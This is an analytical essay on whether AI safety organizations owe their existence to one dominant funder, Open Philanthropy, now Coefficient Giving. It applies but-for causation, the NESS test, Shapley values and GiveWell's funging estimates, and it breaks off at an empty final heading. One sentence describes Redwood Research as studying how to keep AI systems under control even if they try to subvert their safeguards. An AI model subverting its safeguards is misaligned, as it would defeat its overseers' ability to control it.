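# Does an Organization Exist Because of One Donor? Judging Nonprofits' Dependence on a Dominant Funder, with Evidence from AI Safety

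## What does it mean for an organization to exist because of one donor?

Many nonprofits get most of their money from one foundation or one rich person. People who praise or attack such a group often say that it exists because of that donor. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened without the donor's money. Whether it is true depends on who would have funded the group instead, and nobody keeps a record of that. Grant databases and annual accounts list only the actual funders.

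The claim that an organization exists because of one donor comes up often in AI safety, which covers research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The field is young, and for years it has had a dominant funder, meaning a donor that supplies so much of a field's money that its choices shape which organizations exist.

### The donors and their share of the field

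Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. In late 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it now works for other donors too. Besides AI safety, it funds global health, farm animal welfare and many other causes. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away so far, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

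The other donor who comes up is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. In SFF's grant rounds, part-time recommenders judge the applications and Tallinn pays for the grants. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder and covered $29 million of the $63 million that the main round recommended, so the two donors' funding is less separate than it used to be.

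The best current figures for Coefficient's share of AI safety funding are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a platform for public grantmaking. The rows for its thirteen funders add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. For 2026, Coefficient's giving is expected to more than double to $1 billion, but its share would fall to 54% of an expected total of about $1.85 billion.

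These percentages are rough. They cover grantmaking by philanthropic funders and leave out government programs and the AI companies' own safety teams. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants. The $409 million combines Coefficient's AI fund ($324 million) with a second fund for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a lower figure for 2025, $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using $351 million instead of Manifund's $409 million makes the 2025 share 69%.

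The 2026 column is based partly on plans. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without that row, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Its share therefore can't be estimated much more exactly than around 70% in 2025 and above half in 2026. This fits Benjamin Todd's estimate in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written around the end of 2024, that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money.

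A funder's share of the field's total funding can also differ from its share of any one group's budget. Todd thought that groups Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80% of their money from it. A large grant can count toward one year's total while the recipient spends it over three years, as with the $25.6 million BlueDot received in 2025.

### Five claims in one sentence

"It exists because of Open Philanthropy" can mean that without the donor, nobody would have founded the organization, it would close now, it would be smaller, it would have started later, or it would do different work. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

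An organization has *founding dependence* on a donor if it would not have started without that donor, and *continuing dependence* if it would not survive losing that donor now. Founding dependence never changes, but continuing dependence can come and go as other donors arrive, run out of money or lose interest. A group may owe its start to one foundation and have plenty of willing funders ten years later. Another may start on small gifts from many people, then grow on one donor's money to a size that nobody else could fund.

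ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a program that trains new AI safety researchers, shows how hard it is to verify the founding claim. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. But the students already thought such a program should exist before they received the money. Without the grant, they might have dropped the idea, found another donor a year later, or run something smaller in their spare time. The facts are consistent with all three possibilities, and only the first would be founding dependence.

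It is easier to believe that an organization owes its size to one donor than that it owes its existence to one. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. That is about $35 million a year, roughly what SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025. Redwood might well carry on without Coefficient, but it is difficult to see who else would fund it at that size.

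The timing of a grant can matter as much as its size. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and make plans. If that is right, a donor who only helped a group start two years earlier still did something substantial, even though the claim "it would not exist without us" is false.

Budgets are least useful for judging the claim about different work. Coefficient encourages grantees to bring it bigger plans, including larger budgets for computing. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also warned against the opposite of a passive funder, one that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". A group could have three other donors ready to pay its bills and still have changed its research agenda to suit its current donor.

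### The organization and the work

An organization is a legal entity with a name and a bank account, but most people who care whether it exists care about what it does. Either the entity or its work can continue without the other.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for small AI safety projects, closed in August 2026, but much of its work may continue. Manifund reports that a new fund took its place with about $0.9 million of the old fund's money, and that several of the outgoing managers planned to keep making grants part-time through two other bodies. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator.

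Anyone who claims that an organization depends on a donor has to specify what would be missing without that donor. Suppose a donor pays five researchers to leave an AI company's safety team and start an institute. Without the donor, the institute wouldn't exist, but the five researchers would still be working on safety at the company, perhaps doing some of the same research with less freedom to publish it. The donor's contribution is the difference between those two situations, which is smaller than the institute's whole output and could even be negative. In a similar real case, Coefficient wants more founders from among "staff currently working at frontier AI companies" because it thinks many of them could achieve more with their own projects. That may be true, but it implies that they already achieve something in their current jobs.

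Conversely, an organization sometimes keeps its name after losing its donor but drops the program it was known for. Someone who checks only whether its website is still up would count it as having survived.

### Budget share and dependence

People usually judge an organization's dependence on a donor by the percentage of its funding that comes from that donor, but this can mislead. Suppose a policy institute and a research lab each spend $1 million a year. The institute gets $800,000 from one donor, and a second foundation has offered to replace the full amount whenever needed. The lab gets $300,000 from its main donor and the rest from small foundations that have nothing more to give. Nobody else would replace the $300,000, and without it the lab would have $700,000, less than the $800,000 it needs for rent, computing and senior salaries.

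Now suppose both main donors leave. The institute calls the second foundation and carries on with $1 million, while the lab is down to $700,000 and closes. Only the lab existed because of its donor, even though that donor supplied 30% of its budget and the institute's donor supplied 80%. The difference depended on whether someone else would have covered the cost (the chance of this is the *replacement probability*) and on how much money the organization could lose before it had to stop, neither of which appears in the accounts.

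The percentage also depends partly on the organization's own funding policy. Many of the leading grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Policy groups have particular reason to want this because their donors affect how officials see them. When a group limits Good Ventures' share of its budget to a fixed fraction, each dollar from another donor can allow it to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

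Suppose a group spends $2 million and lets Good Ventures pay at most half. If an outside donor who gives $250,000 leaves, the other outside donors still give $750,000, so Good Ventures may also give only $750,000. The budget drops to $1.5 million, a loss of twice the departing donor's gift. Good Ventures' 50% share looks moderate, but it reflects a rule the group chose and is weak evidence of how much Good Ventures would have paid or how the group would cope without it.

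Budget share is still useful. A donor who provides 2% of the budget is rarely the reason an organization exists, while one who provides 95% warrants close investigation. The share shows how much funding the organization would lose if the donor left, but an investigator needs other evidence to judge whether anyone would replace that money.

### One organization or the whole field

"Without Open Philanthropy" can mean two things. In *single removal*, we imagine that the donor doesn't fund one organization but still funds all the others. In *joint removal*, we imagine that it funds no organization in the field.

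Asking what would happen if a dominant funder dropped one organization can give the opposite answer from asking what would happen if it dropped the whole group. Suppose ten organizations each need $1 million from the same funder, and a reserve donor with $1 million to spare would support any of them. Each director can truthfully say, "If our main funder dropped us, we would survive." But if the funder dropped all ten, nine would lose the money because the reserve donor could replace it for only one.

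By Manifund's 2025 figures, Coefficient gave $409 million and the other listed funders gave about $157 million. If one group had lost $5 million from Coefficient, replacing it would have taken about 3% of what the others gave. If every grantee had lost its Coefficient funding at once, the others could have replaced only 38% of it, and only by dropping all their existing grantees. This is a rough sense of scale, not a forecast, because the other funders might have raised more in an emergency.

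A donor may also leave only one part of a field, which falls between the extremes. Todd saw something like this as a recommender in an SFF round, after Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work. Todd guessed that many organizations in the categories Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar (how good a proposal must be to win money) 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. These are one insider's estimates, but they suggest that the remaining donors became much choosier once many groups turned to them at the same time.

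Joint removal also requires deciding exactly who is removed. If only Coefficient's staff were gone, Moskovitz and Tuna would still have their fortune and could hire other advisers. Removing Moskovitz would also eliminate nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, and some of that money would presumably have gone to charity anyway.

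The answer also depends on the date from which we imagine the donor gone. If the donor left today, the field would still have trained people, known organizations and a dozen other funders. Removing the donor from 2015, when Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety and few philanthropists took the subject seriously, requires guessing how the field would have developed since then. Some of today's other funders might never have entered the field, while others might have entered sooner because they saw it was empty.

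### Who makes the claim, and why

Funders make claims of this kind when they report their impact. Coefficient's annual letter counts among its biggest wins that it "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety and security. This is a claim about what would have happened if Coefficient had funded none of the field from 2015 on. It is plausible, but it does not show that each organization in the field would not exist without Coefficient. When Smith asked whether infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding, Berger said it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." That answer is about the absence of all philanthropists, so it could be true even if Tallinn would have readily funded Redwood in Coefficient's place.

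Donors deciding where to give need to know what will happen to a group next year if they don't give. Whether the group needed one donor to get started hardly matters for that. When a group depends on Good Ventures' money, one donor may conclude that it has enough, and another that it is fragile and needs a second source. Coefficient Giving encourages the second view. It says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures declines to fund some good opportunities. Coefficient Giving has an interest in this estimate because it is recruiting such donors, but it has also seen more of the field's proposals than anyone else.

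Critics say an organization exists because of one donor to argue that a movement is one billionaire's creation. In October 2023 Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's network in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing that report in Fortune, described an organization "covertly wielding influence across Washington" by funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places such fellows, has drawn similar criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy and stressed Horizon's ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named Open Philanthropy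 as Horizon's initial funder, but its account was much more neutral and described a nonprofit that helps policymakers keep up with technology.

Friends and critics of Horizon thus agree about who paid first, but that doesn't settle whether its founders would have found the money elsewhere. A funder that wants credit for Horizon has to show that nobody else would have paid, but the critics' case may not depend much on this question. A critic who dislikes technology billionaires placing staff in Congress would have had the same complaint if Tallinn had paid for the fellows. Such a critic has to show that the money changed what the fellows did or whom they listened to, which is the claim about different work.

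## How is credit divided when several donors could have paid?

A funder that claims a group would not exist without its money is using what lawyers call the *but-for test*, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened but for X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in criminal law and in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. The test is appealing because it isolates whether someone's action made a difference, which people care about.

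The test goes wrong in two ways when there are several donors. If either of two donors would have funded an organization without the other, neither passes the test, so nobody gets credit. If the organization needed both donors, both pass, and each can claim credit for the whole organization.

### When either donor would have paid

Suppose two fires reach a house together, each large enough to burn it down. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so under the but-for test neither fire caused the damage. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*. Courts find the test's result absurd and hold both fire-setters liable. The equivalent in philanthropy would be two foundations each sending a group its full annual budget in the same week.

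That must be rare. More often, one donor pays, and another who would have paid learns that the budget is full and spends the money elsewhere. This is *preemption*. In the usual illustration, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although everyone agrees that she broke the bottle. In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2004) thought that overdetermination was a poor test of any theory because people don't know what they want to say about it. They do know what to say about preemption, where one candidate is the cause and the other is only a "backup", so a theory that doesn't distinguish the two is wrong.

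Lewis handled the easier cases of preemption by tracing a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose donor A funds a lab in January, and donor B, who would otherwise have funded it, gives its money to someone else in February. The money in the lab's account depends on A's gift, and by March the lab's salaries depend on that money, because B has nothing left to give. A's gift therefore caused the salaries, even though the lab would have paid them with B's money if A had never given.

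The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different approach, the *NESS test*, which Richard Wright later worked out in detail. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern states the test as requiring that everything in the set actually happened. Each of the two fires counts as a cause because each suffices without the other. In the lab's case, A's payment, the staff and the premises together suffice, but the staff and premises alone do not, so A's payment is a cause. B's payment can't belong to any such set because B never paid.

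Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes with explicit models, in which we change some facts and work out what follows. In Halpern's later version, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, we can remove the suspected cause while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that B did not pay and remove A's payment, the lab has no money, so A's payment was a cause.

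All three approaches make A a cause of the lab's existence by excluding B's response to A's absence. But whether the lab would exist without A depends on that response, so A can have caused the lab to exist even if the lab would have existed without A. The reports about Horizon's first funder support only the claim that the funder caused Horizon to exist, not the claim that Horizon would not exist without it.

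Some lawyers keep the but-for test but describe the result more precisely, asking whether the house would have burned when, where and how it did. If B would have paid the lab four months later, or given it $200,000 less, the lab needed A to open when it did with the payroll it had. This is a fair point about timing and size, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that describing results finely enough makes everything a cause of everything else. Anyone who uses this approach should decide beforehand which differences would matter.

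### When the project needs every donor

Now suppose an institute needs $2 million to open. Two foundations give $1 million each, and no other donor is interested. Each foundation can correctly write in its annual report that the institute would not exist without it, so a reader who adds up the reports will count two institutes instead of one.

In *Shapley values*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nuño Sempere shows how this distorts prices. Suppose that saving a life takes a charity that distributes bed nets, an evaluator that researches the charity, a philosopher who popularizes it and a donor who pays. If each spends $5,000 and all four are necessary, each can report saving a life for $5,000, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. The distortion grows with the number of intermediaries, and AI safety has plenty, including Coefficient and training programs that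 make their own grants.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), saw nothing wrong with several people each counting the whole benefit they produce together. In one of his examples, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and nobody else can help. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If this person counts only a quarter of the miners, 25 lives, leaving looks better, but it would save fifty fewer people overall. To choose correctly, each rescuer has to count all hundred.

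The four claims of a hundred lives are all true, but nobody should add them together, because each is about what would have happened if a different rescuer had been absent and the other three had stayed. Likewise, a foundation can be right about the impact of every grant in its report, but adding up such reports across a field will still exaggerate what the field has achieved.

### The Shapley value

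The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule whose shares always add up to the whole. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever the group can achieve on that person's arrival that it couldn't achieve a moment earlier. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For contributor *i* among *n* contributors, the *Shapley value* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

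where the sum runs over every set S of contributors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of people in S, and v(S) is what they could achieve by themselves. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before *i*.

Suppose a group needs $3 million to exist. Donor A can give $3 million, and donors B and C can give $1.5 million each. The three donors can arrive in six different orders.

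| Order | Money available after each arrival | Who completes the $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $3M, $4.5M, $6M | A |
| A, C, B | $3M, $4.5M, $6M | A |
| B, A, C | $1.5M, $4.5M, $6M | A |
| B, C, A | $1.5M, $3M, $6M | C |
| C, A, B | $1.5M, $4.5M, $6M | A |
| C, B, A | $1.5M, $3M, $6M | B |

A completes the sum in four orders out of six, B in one and C in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under the but-for test, none of them gets any credit, because B and C could fund the group without A, and A could fund it alone.

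A small change in what the others can afford can reverse the but-for result. If B and C had $1.4 million each, together they would fall $200,000 short, and A would go from no credit to full credit. A's Shapley value would also rise, from 2/3 to 1.

The but-for test can also assign responsibility differently when we ask why a group closed instead of why it exists. Suppose nobody pays and the group shuts down. A's refusal passes the test as a cause of the closure, because A could have saved the group alone. B's and C's refusals don't, because neither had enough money to save it alone. A therefore gets full blame for the closure, although A would have gotten no credit if the group had survived with the same donors and the same money.

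The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has four properties. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who would add the same to any group get the same share. Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If two separate projects are combined, each person's credit is the sum of their credits from the two. The rule about people who add nothing can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere suggests it could be. Splitting the total equally among everyone, including people who add nothing, satisfies the other three rules but breaks that one.

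These properties are attractive, but other reasonable rules give different numbers. Halpern describes a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the result depends on a given person. A voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five other votes must switch before that voter's choice decides the outcome. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter gets 1. If A, B and C have all pledged their full amounts, each gets 1/2, because the group would need A's pledge if C withdrew, and would need both B's and C's if A withdrew. The three shares add up to 1.5, and they don't reflect that A pledged twice as much as B or C.

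The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, counts the combinations in which each donor is indispensable. A is indispensable in three (alone, with B, and with C), while B and C are each indispensable in one (together, without A), so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020), a follow-up post, discusses this index and outlines an impossibility theorem under which every method of dividing credit has some unsatisfactory feature. A's two-thirds is therefore the result of one sensible convention, not a measurement.

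### Who counts as a contributor?

The list of contributors can change the shares more than the choice of formula does. If B and C merge into one foundation with $3 million, A's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the money available is the same. If B and C stay separate and we add a founder without whom there would be no group, the founder gets 7/12, A gets 1/4, and B and C get 1/12 each. Sempere found a similar effect in a hypothetical vaccination campaign. A small charity that sent reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counted as one contributor, but about 45,000 when it counted as ten agencies. For AI safety grants, someone would have to decide whether Good Ventures and the staff who advise it are one contributor or two, and I doubt there is a correct answer.

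The shares in the worked example also depend on what each donor could have given, regardless of who paid. If A writes the whole check and B and C keep their money, B and C still hold a third of the credit between them. Sempere accepts this kind of result. In one example, a charity pays $1 million for bed nets, and a government department would have put in $500,000 if the charity had not paid. The department gets a quarter of the credit for nets it did not buy. Anyone who finds that strange can count only the donors who paid, but then A gets all the credit, even if a dozen others would have paid instead.

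Sempere also tried the method on Open Philanthropy, with made-up numbers. The example has 500 possible projects of equal cost. Open Philanthropy can fund 250 of them, and ten smaller foundations can fund 20 each. If each project is 1% less valuable than the one ranked above it, Open Philanthropy gets about 8% of the credit, although it pays for more than half of the funded projects. The smaller foundations could fund the best 200 without it, so its money mostly adds less valuable ones. If nearly all the value lies in the top few projects, its share drops below 1%. If Open Philanthropy is the only funder, it gets 50%, and the projects, which also count as contributors, get the rest.

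The model assumes that all eleven funders rank the projects the same way. Real funders disagree, and a project that only one of them likes depends on that funder no matter how many others have money. Still, the model shows how much a donor's share of the spending can differ from its share of the credit.

### Deciding where to give

Sempere wanted donors to use Shapley values to choose grants as well as to divide credit afterward. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim 15 units on the but-for test. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each can claim only 10. Donors who maximize the credit they can claim this way will choose P, which does 15 units of good instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R,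 so donors who maximize Shapley value will choose Q and R.

People who replied to the post reversed the example. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 toward P. Alice can now complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10 while Bob's money goes to waste. If Alice compares shares of credit, 7.5 against 10, she picks Q, and 5 fewer units are produced. Defenders of the Shapley value answered that Bob's payment is already fixed, so he should no longer count as a player. That is reasonable, but with only one player left, the Shapley value is the difference Alice makes, which is what the but-for test measures.

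Even when neither donor has paid, whether but-for reasoning favors P depends on what each expects the other to do. If Alice thinks Bob will fund R, giving to P achieves nothing, since P would be only half funded, while giving to Q adds 10 units. On these numbers, P is the better bet for Alice only if Bob is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, discusses a choice with the same structure. Each person should predict what the other will do, and when one joint outcome is plainly the best, each can usually expect the other to aim for it. It would also help if the donors talked to each other.

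Dividing credit can also lead donors to fund projects that don't need them. In another of Parfit's rescues, four people are enough to save the hundred miners and a fifth joins them. An equal split and the Shapley value both give each rescuer 20 lives. But the fifth person could have saved ten others elsewhere, and those ten die. A donor who gives to a group that others would have funded in full makes the same mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* uses Parfit's argument against critics of charity who divide the lives saved among everyone who helped.

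A better argument for thinking about shares concerns donors who deal with each other year after year. If a foundation always waits to see whether someone else will pay, other foundations may learn to wait too, and a good group may get nothing. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* overstates the case by calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Donors who can make agreements should look for the plan that does the most good in total, and may then use Shapley values to settle who pays how much. A donor who can't make agreements should include the reactions of others when estimating what a gift will change. The donor's own share of the credit doesn't show which grant to make in either case.

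Parfit's draft also helps when more than one donor would have paid. In 1984 Parfit held that when two people each do enough to kill a third, their acts are wrong because of what they do together. By 1988 Parfit had withdrawn this view and thought it was enough to consider the expected effects of each act, given what each person had reason to believe. Donors rarely know that someone else will pay. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would cover the same budget, A's gift raises the group's chance of getting the money from 70% to 100%. A can't take full credit for the group's existence, but the gift still made a difference in expectation.

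### Which measure fits which question?

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes three uses of the word "cause": to predict what will follow from certain conditions, to explain how something came about, and to attribute responsibility for it. Much of the disagreement about credit comes from using a measure made for one of these purposes for another.

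A donor choosing the next grant needs to predict the but-for difference it will make, adjusted for the chance that others will pay. A historian explaining how a group got started can use the NESS test or the Halpern–Pearl definition to identify the donors whose money actually helped start it. Several funders who want to divide the credit for a finished project without double counting can use Shapley values, as long as they publish the list of contributors and what they assumed each could have paid.

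The claim that an organization exists because of Open Philanthropy means that it wouldn't exist without Open Philanthropy, and a donor's share of credit doesn't determine whether that is true. Donor A had a Shapley value of two-thirds but was entirely replaceable. If ten donors each supply a tenth of a budget that a group can't cut, and nobody else would step in, each has a Shapley value of only 10%, but the group would close if any one of them left.

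## How is the chance that another donor would have paid estimated?

Nobody can observe what other donors would have done, so an investigator can at best estimate a replacement probability and give some evidence for it. The charity evaluator GiveWell has probably done the most detailed public work on estimating it. GiveWell directs money to health programs in poor countries, where several large funders often consider paying for the same program. It publishes its guesses and the arithmetic behind them, and it has occasionally checked what happened when an expected donor didn't pay.

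### What a gift achieves if others might have paid

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a vaccination program that the government would otherwise have funded. The children get their vaccines either way, so the donor's effect is whatever the government buys with the $1 million it saved. This is *funging*, in which one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient and spend the difference elsewhere. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares it to a wedding registry, where the other guests buy different presents if a great-aunt has already bought the toaster.

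Usually the donor doesn't know whether anyone else would have paid. Let *p* be the replacement probability, *V* the value of the funded work, and *u* the value of what the other donor does with the freed money. There is a 1 − p chance that nobody else would have paid, in which case the gift achieves V. There is a p chance that somebody would have, in which case it achieves only u. On average,

effect of the gift = (1 − p)V + pu

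A high p reduces a donor's impact only slightly when u is close to V. In an explanation of its impact estimates, which it has since updated, GiveWell (2021) imagines someone giving $50 to a vitamin A program that GiveWell was going to fund anyway. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next-best option, malaria nets. Although p is 1 here, the donor's impact falls only by the difference in value between two very good programs. If the other donor had better judgment, u could even be larger than V.

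If an organization couldn't have done without a donor's money, the chance that it exists because of that donor is 1 − p, whatever the value of u. When p is 90%, the donor may have done a lot of good by freeing other donors' money, but the organization would probably have existed anyway.

The formula treats replacement as all or nothing. If other donors might cover part of the cost, p can stand for the share we expect them to cover, provided that half the money does about half the good. This assumption is reasonable for medicine, but less so for a research lab that has to close if its budget falls below some minimum.

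### Malaria medicine in three places

Seasonal malaria chemoprevention gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial drugs when malaria is worst. GiveWell funds it through the charity Malaria Consortium. The other likely funders are the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. In 2024 GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of them would pay if GiveWell didn't in Nigeria's Sokoto state, and a 65% chance in Togo. It thought the Global Fund's other uses for the money were about 14% as valuable as chemoprevention.

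- Sokoto: 0.80V + 0.20 × 0.14V ≈ 0.83V
- Togo: 0.35V + 0.65 × 0.14V ≈ 0.44V

A gift in Togo therefore keeps about half as much of its apparent value as one in Sokoto. In its final estimates, GiveWell rated the program in Sokoto as around 30 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, and the program in Togo as around 11 times. The difference in funging alone would lower 30 to about 16, so other factors must account for the rest of the gap. Cost is probably one of them. In March 2024, GiveWell made a grant in Togo at $12 per child treated and another in Borno, which like Sokoto is in Nigeria, at $6.

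The 14% figure is an estimate for Burkina Faso, and GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) gives the full calculation. GiveWell measures benefits in units, where one unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year. It estimated that $1 million of chemoprevention there produces about 105,000 units, and that the same money would produce about 15,000 in the Global Fund's other programs. If p is 50%, the gift is worth half of 105,000 plus half of 15,000, or 60,000 units, which is 43% less than 105,000.

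Where chemoprevention does less good per dollar, the value of a freed dollar is a larger fraction of V. This is probably true in Togo. A p of 65% and a u of 14% would give a cut for funging of 56%, but the largest cut GiveWell published for any location was 51%.

The value of u is also a guess. GiveWell estimated it as a weighted average of the value of the Global Fund's other work, based on where reallocated money went between 2017 and 2019. Its estimates ranged from half as good as cash for some malaria spending to 13.6 times as good for other preventive malaria drugs, with an average of about 4.6 times. If all the freed money in Burkina Faso had gone to those drugs, the loss from funging would have been about 28% instead of 43%, with p unchanged.

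### Counting other people's money

A gift can also lead others to spend more on the same work, which is called *leverage*. In 2018 GiveWell explained how it accounts for leverage, using the example of an invented charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The government then spends $5,000 on handing out the pills, which save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. There are at least three ways to calculate the cost per life saved in this example.

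| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life | When GiveWell used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's spending | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 | 2011 |
| Count the government's spending at half, because its alternative was half as effective | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 | 2014–2016 |
| Count only the charity's spending, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 | 750 | about $6.67 | From late 2017 |

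GiveWell prefers the last method because it compares the world with the charity to the world without it. Like other but-for figures, the result can't be added to any impact the government claims for the same pills.

The choice of method mattered a lot for some charities. Governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs of deworming programs supported by the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, and GiveWell thought most of those resources would otherwise have done less good. The charity looked twice as cost-effective under the new method as it did when all costs were counted equally. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, GiveWell subtracts only 0.3% from its chemoprevention estimate for leverage. The government contributes about $118,000 of staff time and other resources for each $1 million from Malaria Consortium, but GiveWell thinks the other uses of those resources are much less valuable.

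### Where the probabilities come from

In the 2018 post, GiveWell guessed that without Malaria Consortium's money, the marginal chemoprevention program (the next in line for funding) had about a 70% chance of getting no money. For bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), the figure was about 40%, because more funders were interested in nets. In the formula, p was therefore about 30% for chemoprevention and 60% for nets. By the end of 2023, GiveWell was using a separate p for each location, ranging from 10% to 65% for chemoprevention.

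GiveWell based its 50% estimate for Burkina Faso mostly on how other funders had behaved and how much money they had. The country's program had been fully funded since at least 2019, and the Global Fund had once moved money into it from elsewhere. Both facts suggested somebody would fill a gap. But the Global Fund's malaria budget had barely grown, while the population and prices were rising, so GiveWell lowered its guess from 60% to 50%.

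A reader of the 2024 post asked whether such numbers came "out of a hat," and why GiveWell didn't give ranges. A staff member replied that the numbers are "necessarily subjective guesses," and added that GiveWell needs a single best guess to decide whether to make the grant, but gives ranges in its longer reports. For Burkina Faso, the middle half of GiveWell's range for the loss from funging runs from 23% to 64%. If all of that uncertainty were about p, the corresponding range for p would be about 27% to 75%.

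I think the reply is good enough for GiveWell's purpose. Across that whole range, the program comes out at 11 to 24 times as good as cash, above the threshold of 10 that GiveWell was using, so it could make the grant without knowing p precisely. But someone who wants to know whether the program existed because of GiveWell learns only that the chance was between a quarter and three quarters.

Asking the other donors what they would do may not help much. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to pay, it has a reason to support something else instead. Neither has an incentive to be honest, so a donor who says "we wouldn't have funded this" may be hoping that the other will pay.

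Other donors' plans may also have changed in response to the donor being judged. GiveWell has seen national malaria programs ask the Global Fund for less because they expected money from Malaria Consortium. In such cases, the Global Fund is missing from a budget partly because GiveWell is funding the work, so GiveWell raises its estimate of p. Economists have used much larger datasets to study whether grants generally displace other income in this way.

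Donors who try to fund only the best work face a further difficulty, because other donors are often looking for it too. In April 2025, GiveWell (2025) saw a moderately high risk of displacing the Global Fund in Mozambique's Nampula province, which it understood to be the country's top priority for chemoprevention. Two months later, GiveWell thought the risk was low in Chad because other funders were unlikely to pay for the new districts (*Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)*, 2025).

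Suppose one project is worth 100 and has a 70% chance that another donor would have paid for it, while a second is worth 60 and has a 10% chance. If the other donor would have paid, funding the project frees that donor's money for other uses, worth 14 in both cases. Funding the first project then achieves about 40, and funding the second achieves about 55. A donor who follows the formula may therefore end up with a portfolio of less valuable projects that depend on that donor.

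### What happened when the expected donor didn't pay

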